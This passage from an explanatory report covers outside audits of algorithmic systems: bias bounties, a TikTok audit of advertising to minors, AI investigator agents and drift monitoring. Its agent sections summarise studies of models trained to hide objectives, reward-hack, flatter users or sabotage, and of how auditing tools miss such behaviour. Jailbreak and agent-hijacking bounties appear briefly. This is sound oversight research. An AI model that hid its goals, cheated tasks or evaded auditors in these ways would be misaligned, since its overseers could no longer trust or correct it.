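where p is the chance that another day's work produces a report the sponsor will pay for, R is the reward and c is the cost of the day. If a day costs $300 in lost earnings and the reward is $5,000, it is worth continuing while the chance is above 6 percent. People find the obvious flaws first, so the chance falls and eventually they stop. If the sponsor pays only the first person to report a flaw, and half of all valid reports are duplicates, the break-even chance doubles to 12 percent.

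The payout rule also influences where people look. Suppose a day spent looking for racial bias, which is on the sponsor's list of harms, has a 10 percent chance of success. A day spent checking how the system treats people who have just left hospital has a 50 percent chance of finding a problem, but that problem isn't on the list. With a $5,000 bounty, the first search earns an average of $500 a day and the second earns nothing. The list therefore has the same weakness as an auditor's criteria, because somebody has to think of a harm before anyone gets paid for finding it.

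A sponsor can let judges reward unexpected findings, but then nobody knows in advance how large the reward for one will be. People also look for faults out of curiosity, anger, or a desire for recognition, and the formula leaves out these motives.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

In 2018 Twitter, now X, began using an algorithm to crop photos in timelines. The algorithm was trained on records of where people look first in a picture, and it centred each crop on the spot it predicted would attract the most attention. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the algorithm favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Many other users then ran their own tests.

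Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff had already tested for this problem by putting two faces in one image and recording which one the algorithm picked. They did this 200 times for each of four pairs of groups and found no racial or gender bias.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that a larger analysis did find bias. The algorithm's choices differed from an even split by 8 percent in favour of women over men and 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people, with a racial gap of 7 percent among women alone. The first test may have been too small. In 200 trials, chance often moves the result by three or four points, so a test of that size would usually miss a 4-point gap.

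Staff also checked whether the algorithm cropped photos to women's bodies, and found no evidence that it did. But in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) argued that fairness metrics alone can't capture harms to how people are represented, because even an algorithm that treated every group equally would stop people from choosing how to present themselves. Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped in May 2021.

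That July the company announced what it called the industry's first bias bounty. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) offered everyone the model and its code for a week and asked for harms "beyond what we identified ourselves". Five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that eight entries had arrived by the last evening and four times as many by the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to grade them.

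| Prize | What the entry showed | Had Twitter tested for it? |
|---|---|---|
| First | The algorithm preferred slim, young, lighter-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces | Race and gender, but not age or weight |
| Second | It rarely chose people with white hair, and could crop out wheelchair users | No |
| Third | It preferred English to Arabic script in memes | No |
| Most innovative | It preferred emojis with lighter skin | Only in photos of people |
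| Most generalisable | Adding a border round an image prevented the crop | No |

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces with a computer model, changed their features and checked which versions the algorithm favored. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, other entries described harms to veterans and religious groups, and several entries reported similar harms.

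So most of the prizewinning entries contained something new. The contest is good evidence that outsiders can quickly find harms an internal team hasn't considered, especially when they can run the actual model.

### What the scoring rewarded

Twitter wanted a scoring scheme concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to allow unexpected ones. For example, *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, an entry by Cambridge computer scientist Anita Lilla Verő, tested the algorithm on photos of homes and possessions from families with different incomes. The algorithm tended to pick poorer families' rooms, apparently because they were more cluttered, and richer families' objects, which were shinier or had logos.

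Verő also estimated the entry's score. Stereotyping and under-representation were worth 20 points each, erasure 15 and damage to reputation 8, for a total of 63. Verő then multiplied this by the sum of five further ratings:

63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 396.9

The ratings covered damage, the number of users affected, likelihood, justification and clarity. Twitter had not tested income as a category, but Verő could still earn points by describing the harm in terms that counted under the scheme.

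Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, praised the scheme but objected to extra points for harms that affect more people. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, told Tech Brew that the extra points would discourage researchers from looking for bias against small groups such as trans people. The effect on the score may have been modest. If Verő had entered 1.0 instead of 1.3 for users affected, the total would have fallen by about 5 percent, though that could still decide who wins a prize in a close contest.

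When the judges and staff read the entries, they also saw that some important findings had scored too low to win, so the team created a category of honourable mentions for them. That was sensible, but entrants couldn't have counted on it beforehand.

The prize money can't explain why so many people took part. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* reports that the five winners shared $7,000 and everyone else got nothing. Across about 32 entries, that averages roughly $220 per entry, less than the cost of one day's work in the earlier example.

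AlgorithmWatch also considered the algorithm relatively unimportant, and noted that anyone could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account. A bad crop is easier to spot than an unfair refusal, which may look reasonable.

Kulynych told The Next Web (*Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021) that a week-long bounty left too little time for rigour, but that early hints of harm are better than waiting years for proof. He also warned that many harms result from a system's design. Software that spreads clickbait to keep people engaged is doing what the company built it to do, so the company may see no bug to fix. Managers may likewise see no bug in value drift if they caused it by tuning the system towards a target they still want.

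Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following year and dismissed nearly all of the team.

### Bounties in 2025 and 2026

Most bounty money still goes to security flaws. OpenAI paid for 409 of them between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) covers the increase the company announced in November.

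These programmes can find serious problems. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. They reported the flaws through the bounty programme, and OpenAI fixed them.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety risks, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500, less than a twentieth of the current maximum for security bugs. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that researchers must make an agent misbehave at least half the time to earn a reward, and that the company excludes problems that are widely known or easy to find. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts some flaws outside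 its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

These rules work for faults that an engineer can reproduce and fix, but not for drift, because nobody could reproduce the welfare agency's growing strictness towards ill people with a single prompt.

Other OpenAI bounties are narrower still. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) each offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get past the model's safeguards on a fixed set of questions. This tests a known safeguard well, but participants are looking for a failure the company has already defined.

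Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury co-founded, planned a series of ten bias bounties with more varied themes. Its first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict whether a prompt will lead a chatbot into problems such as bias or misdirection. The organisers still chose the problems, although entrants could choose their own methods.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

Adversarial auditors don't always need a sponsor. In December 2025 a Slovak team, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, created TikTok accounts for imaginary users to find out whether the platform targeted minors with advertising (*The DSA's Blind Spot*, 2026). They paired each account for a 16- or 17-year-old with one for a 20- or 21-year-old of the same gender, location and interest, and ran both at the same time. TikTok could tell the users' ages only from the birth dates given at registration.

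The team spent a day establishing each account's interest in beauty, fitness or gaming by having a bot search for relevant videos, watch them to the end, and like and bookmark them. For the next ten days the bot used TikTok for an hour a day, doing the same with relevant videos and skipping the rest. TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos in total. An AI model sorted these by whether they contained advertising and on what topic, and its labels for the type of advertising matched those of human checkers in roughly nine cases out of ten. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, set up with an interest in politics, because the model classified their videos poorly.

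The Digital Services Act bans profiling minors for advertising, but it counts something as an advert only if a platform displays it "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The ban therefore covers a video that a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show, but not one that it pays an influencer to post, even though a teenager may see much the same thing.

TikTok looked good under the legal definition of advertising. The three minors' accounts saw only 28 adverts that met the definition, compared with 515 for the adults' accounts, and the team found no consistent sign of profiling. The minors also saw 237 promotional videos from influencers and brands, which fall outside the definition. Only 14 of these carried the label that TikTok's rules require. The table shows how often videos of this kind matched each account's interest, and how common the same topic was among the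 promotional videos shown to other accounts in the same age group.

| Account | Influencer and brand promotions | Matched its interest | Same topic on other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 148 | 92% | 6% |
| Beauty, adult | 240 | 64% | 4% |
| Fitness, minor | 45 | 89% | 5% |
| Fitness, adult | 233 | 92% | 25% |
| Gaming, minor | 44 | 93% | 0% |
| Gaming, adult | 93 | 88% | 1% |

Solarova and colleagues emphasise that the gap between these two percentages was five to eight times larger for minors than the equivalent gap for legally defined adverts shown to adults. That comparison changes the kind of content as well as the age group. For influencer and brand promotions alone, the gap was large for both groups, at 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 points for adults.

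The study also can't show that TikTok targets promotions specifically. The accounts had liked every relevant video they saw, and a feed full of make-up videos will contain make-up promotions even if the software ignores who paid for them. The gap in the law exists either way. An official auditor using the Act's definition would have counted 28 adverts on the minors' accounts and found little wrong, while the outsiders counted 265 because they started by asking what a teenager would see.

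### Audits led by users

People who use a system every day may notice things that experts don't measure. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 21 people examined two search tools that ranked Wikipedia articles. One tool matched keywords, and its results for the query "famous doctor" scored 0.09 on a standard measure of relevance that runs from 0 to 1. The other used a neural network to interpret the query, and its results scored 1.

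The participants preferred the second tool but still found faults with it. They noticed that nearly all the doctors were men and most were European, and they asked how the tool measured fame, where the articles came from and how to report a bad result. The relevance score did not reflect any of this. Before the test, the organisers had prompted some of these concerns by showing participants a search for "chemist" that returned few women.

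The last task revealed a weakness in this kind of audit. The researchers had moved an unrelated biography from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. The participants accepted the results until the organisers urged them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the tool's earlier success had made people less suspicious. A decision system that writes fluent, sensible refusal letters could have the same effect.

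AI systems that adapt to each user make outside testing harder. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that most simulated tests start with no history, so they miss harms that develop over months of use. A user's view can also change. Someone might at first enjoy recommendations for food from their culture, then come to see them as stereotyping. Cha wants people to be able to report harm as they encounter it, but warns that this could burden minorities with extra work and require them to give up more privacy. The paper presents no new data, but it cites studies in which users found cultural stereotypes and poor depictions of disability that developers had overlooked.

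Users can't report a harm they can't perceive. Someone who never sees a job advert doesn't know what they missed. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, some harms are spread so thinly that individuals may not feel them. The man whose debt waiver the agency refused has the same problem, since he sees only his own case.

A charity could collect decisions from many such people. Suppose people who were refused are three times as likely to send theirs in as people who got a waiver. If the true waiver rate fell from 60 percent to 30 percent, the rate in the charity's files would fall from 33 percent to 12.5 percent. Both figures would be too low, but the drop would be obvious. As with appeals, though, publicity alone could produce a similar change.

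### Legal risk and access

Researchers who test a system without permission risk legal trouble or losing their accounts. The TikTok accounts may have broken the platform's terms of service, but the researchers interpret a provision of the Digital Services Act as permitting this for research on systemic risks. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake profiles would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers studying political adverts.

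A bounty gives people permission to test, but often on the sponsor's conditions. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), Kenway, François and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League warn that organisations typically have a right to keep reports secret, and that the businesses that run bounties tend to side with those organisations. A company could pay for evidence of unfair treatment and then keep it from the public. The report calls for stronger legal protection for outside researchers, fair pay, and efforts to recruit people who aren't programmers.

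Welfare systems are harder to test than social media. Real case files contain medical and financial records, so outsiders can't read them, and anyone who sends the agency an invented claim may be committing fraud. The agency could let people submit invented claims to a copy of its decision system. A tester could then change only the hospital letter in a claim and see whether the decision changed. To detect drift, the tester would also need the old version of the system. The test wouldn't cover anything that happens when staff handle real claims.

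Someone must then review the submissions. Twitter's staff struggled to grade about 32 entries in a weekend, and a popular bounty could attract thousands, many trivial or duplicate. Excluding known problems, as OpenAI does, saves time, but it also means that nobody earns anything for showing that a known harm has got worse.

### Paying people to look for slow change

Bounties give people little reason to look for drift. An outsider needs comparable decisions from different years to prove a change, and *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that AI developers often keep incomplete documentation and logs. If gathering and comparing old decisions takes 20 days at $300 a day, the work costs $6,000, so a $5,000 reward wouldn't cover it even if the searcher were certain to succeed.

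A regulator could raise the reward for showing a change over time, or pay outsiders a fixed fee to repeat the same tests every few months. Solarova and colleagues plan to run their TikTok audit again, which could show whether the targeting has changed since December 2025. Unlike a bounty, a fixed fee would pay for the many repeats that find nothing new. The regulator would then have to decide which tests to repeat, so it would make sense to reserve some of the budget for people who want to test something else.

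## AI investigator agents

Repeating the same tests every few months is tedious for people but easy to automate. AI developers and academics have built *investigator agents*, AI agents that form and test their own hypotheses about how another AI system behaves. These agents can pursue anything that looks odd, as a human examiner would, and can read far more than a person can. In most published tests of these agents, researchers planted a fault in a chat model or coding assistant and checked whether the agent found it.

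### How an investigator agent works

An investigator agent is usually a general-purpose language model with a set of tools and instructions to find out what is unusual or harmful about a *target*, the system under investigation. The most basic tools let it converse with the target. More advanced ones let it write the opening words of the target's reply, search the target's training data or read its *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

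The agent works in a loop. It asks the target a range of questions, notices something strange, guesses at an explanation and tests it. In a 2025 example from Anthropic, an agent examined its target's internal activity, guessed that the target recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. When the agent reaches its limit on time or text, it writes up its conclusions, and a *judge*, usually another language model, scores them.

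Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool that outside researchers also use, splits this work between an auditor model and a judge model. People first write a *seed*, a short description of a scenario to try. In one seed, the auditor plays a partner in a wealth management firm who asks the target model, an AI adviser, for recommendations. The target can read a file showing that it will soon be instructed to favour risky investments for every client. The auditor invents the details, simulates any software the target uses, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. The judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions. People read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

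This process depends on someone's prior idea of harm in several places. The table shows how each could keep an agent from noticing that a welfare agency's decision system now gives illness less weight when deciding whether to waive debts.

| Where the idea enters | Example | How the agent could miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the behaviour | "Look for deception" | The refusal letters are honest |
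| Seed scenarios | The target learns that someone plans to shut it down | No scenario involves a sick person with a debt |
| Judge's dimensions | Self-preservation, deceiving users | A polite, lawful refusal scores low on all of them |

Petri's judge also has broad dimensions such as "needs attention", which could catch a harm that nobody foresaw. But it scores each transcript separately, so it could miss a pattern of refusals that each look ordinary.

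Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and that Petri relied on people for good hypotheses. Models have improved a lot since then, but Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) still advises people to look for ideas in real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The update added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, but a longer list of seeds, like a longer list of metrics, covers more while still being limited to what somebody thought of.

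### Games with a planted answer

Researchers can measure how well an investigation works if they already know what is wrong with the target. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever its grading software scored highly, even when the software was mistaken, and to keep this aim secret. The model picked up dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, because it had learned that the software scored them highly. Four teams of people who knew none of this then tried to work out its objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, which could chat with the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not.

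Anthropic later gave the same game to an investigator agent, which won 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. If each copy had an independent 13 percent chance, ten copies would produce at least one right answer about 75 percent of the time, but the right answer would still have to be identified. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may overstate how well it performs.

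A second Anthropic agent searched more broadly by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had described to it, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the agents did much better when someone told them what to look for.

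### Why good tools didn't always help

AuditBench is a larger set of such games. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or withholding information from people who might harm animals. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, with one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and training method.

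The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to offer ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. It played 16 times against each model with each set of tools. Using only ordinary conversation, it won 35.5 percent of its games.

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran Petri on every model with its default seeds and gave the agent the 50 highest-scoring transcripts, with summaries. This lowered the overall success rate to 30.9 percent, but the effect varied greatly between behaviours. For models that give in to users who are wrong, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 games with Petri's transcripts and 17 without them. Petri's long conversations suit this behaviour, which single questions only sometimes reveal.

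For models with the animal welfare behaviour, success fell from 60 games to 37. The default seeds mostly stage dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so they reveal little about how a model answers questions about animals. The transcripts also distracted the agent. When it had read the summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, it more often missed a behaviour that it usually found by questioning the target broadly.

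Other tools failed for different reasons. One makes the target continue a piece of raw text, but agents never used it in two thirds of the games that offered it. When software generated varied prompts for this tool, the success rate reached 58 percent, the best of any setup. Another tool altered the targets' activations to make them more honest, but the targets then reported faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3 percent.

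Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents took it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An agent that noticed fewer waivers for sick people could likewise mistake drift for stricter treatment of poor evidence.

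These success rates may soon be outdated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a better tool for making targets honest. On AuditBench's document-trained models, agents found the planted behaviour in 83 to 91 percent of games with this tool, up from 35 to 39 percent with the original.

It is also unclear whether drift would be harder to find than these behaviours. It might be easier, because a drifted system needn't hide anything, whereas AuditBench's models resist confessing. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow, deliberate training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely, as drift might.

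### Behaviour that nobody has described

The best evidence that an auditor's briefing matters comes from Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on tasks that have no honest solution, a form of reward hacking. They tried four pairings of auditor and target, usually with 20 audits per setup, and three judge models scored the results from 1 to 10.

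When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, the average score was 1.7. It rose to 6.1 when Slater and colleagues gave the auditor the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of Grok's performance on it. Scores also rose in the other three pairings. Most of the increase remained when the auditors received only the abstract, so they probably gained more from its ideas for tempting a model to cheat than from learning the targets' habits in the transcripts.

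The scores are judges' ratings and don't measure how often the models cheated. The increase disappeared when the researchers presented reward hacking through a different set of scenarios, and extra material had no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested. So a description doesn't always help an auditor, but the experiment shows that a low score can be misleading, since someone who saw only the 1.7 might have concluded that Grok hardly ever cheats.

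A description of reward hacking wasn't enough for the auditors in that first test. Somebody can write a better description of a well-known behaviour, but if nobody has described a behaviour, a low score may only show that the auditor didn't know how to look for it.

In *Distill to Detect* (2026), Talaei, Chinta and colleagues studied a case closer to value drift. They gave one small language model a mild preference for the soft drink Fanta and another a preference for owls. Both models behaved normally on unrelated subjects. Petri's default scenarios and dimensions concern harmful conduct, so the researchers replaced them with ones about preferences.

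Even with that hint, Petri identified the Fanta preference in only 33 percent of 30 sessions and the owl preference in 37 percent. AuditBench's agent identified them in 17 and 13 percent, respectively. Talaei and colleagues didn't consider one successful session enough to count a model as caught, because an investigator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which session got it right.

### From chat models to case files

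To investigate a decision system, an agent would have to look for statistical patterns in thousands of decisions, because a single decision, such as a refused waiver, proves almost nothing. By contrast, a chat transcript can be damning by itself, for example if it shows a model lying to a user.

An investigator agent could start by rerunning files on a copy of the system with the hospital letters removed, the same test that would help the sick man in court. If the system waives 30 percent of the debts with the letters and 25 percent without them, the letters raise the waiver rate by five percentage points. Like an outside tester, the agent would still need the old version of the system or its old decisions to detect drift.

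Real files also avoid the problem that a target may recognise an invented scenario as a test. The changes in Petri 2.0 reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47 percent, but some targets then overlooked the subtler temptations. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase as inspiration, one reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. They couldn't tell whether the codebase made the auditor less inventive or the target better behaved.

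The system's logs would be another source of evidence. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a security company's own software for sorting millions of steps in agents' logs. The software groups similar steps and lets people or other agents search them, which is much cheaper than having a large model read everything. But Dar warns that "an old taxonomy can force a stale lens on new data", so someone has to keep revising the groups. For example, steps would still be sorted into a category called "medical evidence supplied" at the usual rate even as that evidence lost its influence.

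Files and logs don't normally show what happened to a person afterwards. If a refused waiver leads to an eviction, the eviction is probably recorded in another office. Linking the two records would help the agent judge how much harm a decision did, as linking scores to diagnoses did in the study of the health algorithm, but it would also put more of people's private information in one place.

An agency could protect privacy by running the agent on its own computers and removing names from the files. But removing every identifying detail could hide the reason the system treats someone differently, such as a rare illness or a recent separation. The agent's notes would also need protection because they could contain medical histories.

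A limited search of research papers found no 2026 trial of an investigator agent on an institution's real decisions, although agencies or vendors may have run trials without publishing them. The closest match was *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated public service work. One institution used the test to choose a model. An agent's behavior counted as a failure if it wrote documents that contradicted the records, probed the limits of what it was allowed to do or took invalid actions. The institution chose Mistral-Small-2603 and deployed it on its own platform.

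That is a sensible way to choose a model, but each scenario's author marks the facts that should settle the case and records the correct result in advance. The test can show that a model ignores a file, but it doesn't cover harms that the author left out.

### Scoring an investigation without an answer key

In AuditBench, the agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. A welfare agency would get ten guesses without knowing whether any were right. With decision records, the agent can at least check each guess on files it hasn't read, as the human examiner did.

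An agent that can easily test many hypotheses will also raise more false alarms. If it tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 will look true by chance. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5 percent, but makes small changes harder to detect. With 200 ill applicants' files from each year, a fall in waivers from 60 to 30 percent would easily pass the stricter test. A fall from 60 to 50 percent would need about 800 files from each year to have an even chance of passing.

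When the agent finds nothing, its report is harder to interpret. To test whether the agent could have revealed a problem, the agency could plant a fault, for instance by making a copy of its system that quietly gives less weight to illness, and see how often the agent finds it. METR asked the same question about Anthropic's safety procedure.

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its system has drifted, and the agent finds planted drift 42 percent of the time. If the agent finds real drift just as often and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance of drift only to about 13 percent. If real drift is harder to find and the agent would catch only 13 percent of it, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 18 percent.

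In the games, researchers decided what counted as bad when they chose what to plant. If an agent confirmed a change in waivers, an official or legislator would still have to judge whether the change was bad.

### Varied investigators and shared blind spots

One obvious response to these low success rates is to use several different agents, and some evidence supports this. In AuditBench, agents with and without Petri's transcripts found different behaviours. In Slater and colleagues' study, the same target got an average reward-hacking score of 4.8 with Grok 4.5 as auditor and 1.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol, before either auditor had any extra material.

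But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent opinions in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

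The models in this test voted on reading comprehension questions. Investigators search, and a single success may be enough, so variety among them could help more than it would in a vote. It won't help them find something that none of them would think to look for.

Judges may also score systems that resemble them too leniently. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Anthropic saw a hint of the same bias in Petri, where GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did.

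A welfare agency's worst option would be to use the same model to decide cases and to investigate those decisions. If the model gives little weight to hospital letters, it will refuse a waiver that depends on one and later rate the refusal as reasonable. A model from another company might do the same, since developers train their models on much of the same text. A former claimant reviewing the case is more likely to object to the refusal.

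### Looking inside the model

Access to a target's activations could reveal things that don't appear in its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

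Anthropic tested this on the model with the chocolate recipes. Without access to the training data, an auditor with the new tool found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time. With other tools for reading activations, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. This is an improvement, but the rate is still low. Anthropic also warns that the tool's descriptions can be wrong and take too much computation to produce for every word of a long transcript.

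*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a description of the hidden behaviour. The researchers train a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The two models then differ most on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour or nearly do. One test model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user gushed about Harry Potter, and the method ranked groups of related prompts near the top of the 518 groups tested. A model wrote the prompts without being told about the hidden behaviours, although the researchers specified a few of the related groups by hand.

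This works for behaviour that is rare in everyday use. Drift in a waiver system would appear in everyday files, so if those files were in the training set, the clean model would learn the drift too and the difference would disappear. The agency would do better to compare the system with its own earlier version, as in model diffing. Talaei and colleagues did something similar when they trained a small add-on to imitate the difference between the altered model and the original. This exaggerated the hidden preferences, and Petri then found the preference for Fanta in every session and the preference for owls in 70 percent.

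An agency that rents a model from a developer may not have access to its activations or earlier versions. The agency would need to ask for both in the contract, before it suspects a problem.

### Human review of odd transcripts

People can notice things in an agent's results that its summary leaves out. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

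The researcher correctly classified all five models. Petri's overall reports and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but their average scores didn't stand out because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and the dimension for bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

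The saboteurs didn't try to hide, and some wrote openly about their plans. A drifted system would produce no such statements, and its refusals wouldn't score highly for bizarreness. An agency's reviewers would instead need to see odd groups of decisions, such as those for the twenty kinds of applicant whose results had changed most, with a few complete files from each. They should also see some randomly chosen groups, in case the agent's criteria for oddness are too narrow.

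Reviewers can influence the agent as well. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) studied AI agents that make judgements in financial audits. The agents resisted pressure from the client whose accounts they were checking. But when an agent gave way to a reviewer's unsupported opinion, it usually re-derived the new figure without mentioning the reviewer, so the reviewer's view appeared in the record as the agent's own reasoning. A welfare manager who thought the fall in waivers was harmless could get a report that agreed and seemed independent. The agency can guard against this by saving the agent's conclusions before anyone comments on them.

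## Monitoring decisions for change without choosing a metric

An investigator agent works by guessing what might be wrong. A monitor could instead compare an agency's recent decisions with a *baseline*, an earlier set of decisions, and raise an alarm at any difference. At the welfare agency, the monitor would report that decisions had changed even if nobody suspected that hospital letters had lost influence, and staff would then look for the reason.

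### Comparing two batches of decisions

A *two-sample test* checks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source. The agency needs an old batch of decisions, a new batch, and a score for how similar any two decisions are. The test then calculates

distance = similarity within the old batch + similarity within the new batch − 2 × similarity between the batches

where each term is an average over pairs of decisions. If nothing has changed, an old decision resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, so the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the monitor shuffles all the decisions together, splits them at random into two batches and calculates the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one.

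In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this test to compare replies from 31 commercial services offering access to Meta's published AI models with replies from the original models. They found that 11 of the services differed. Each check cost less than a dollar. In another experiment, they trained a model on computer code and found that the test could detect a change in how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia. This suggests that an alteration to a model can show up even in unrelated text.

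Monitoring can be even cheaper if the provider reveals the probabilities behind a model's replies. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. They also checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At the prices they used, monitoring one service would cost about 14 cents a year.

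### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The agency could also train a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict whether a decision is old or new. The agency would label several thousand files by period, train the classifier on some, and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be correct about half the time. If it does reliably better, the two periods differ, and an analyst can check which features of the files it relied on.

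Suppose one applicant in ten has been seriously ill, and the waiver rate for these people falls from 60 to 30 percent. For everyone else it rises from 30 to 33.3 percent, so the overall rate stays at 33 percent. Given each applicant's illness and result, the best possible classifier would correctly guess which period a file came from only 53 percent of the time, because most files look the same in both. The agency would need about 1,700 test files for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from random guessing.

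Classifiers can also succeed for trivial reasons. If the agency has redesigned its letters, or left the dates in, the classifier will be right nearly every time without revealing anything about waivers. Someone has to remove such clues first, which means deciding which differences are trivial.

### Putting the differences into words

*Model diffing* means automatically finding and describing differences in behaviour between two models or two versions of one model. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies. Both models in each pair answered the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

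In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. A separate model processes all the replies, and the tool finds the features that appear more often in one model's replies than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues then tested the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts.

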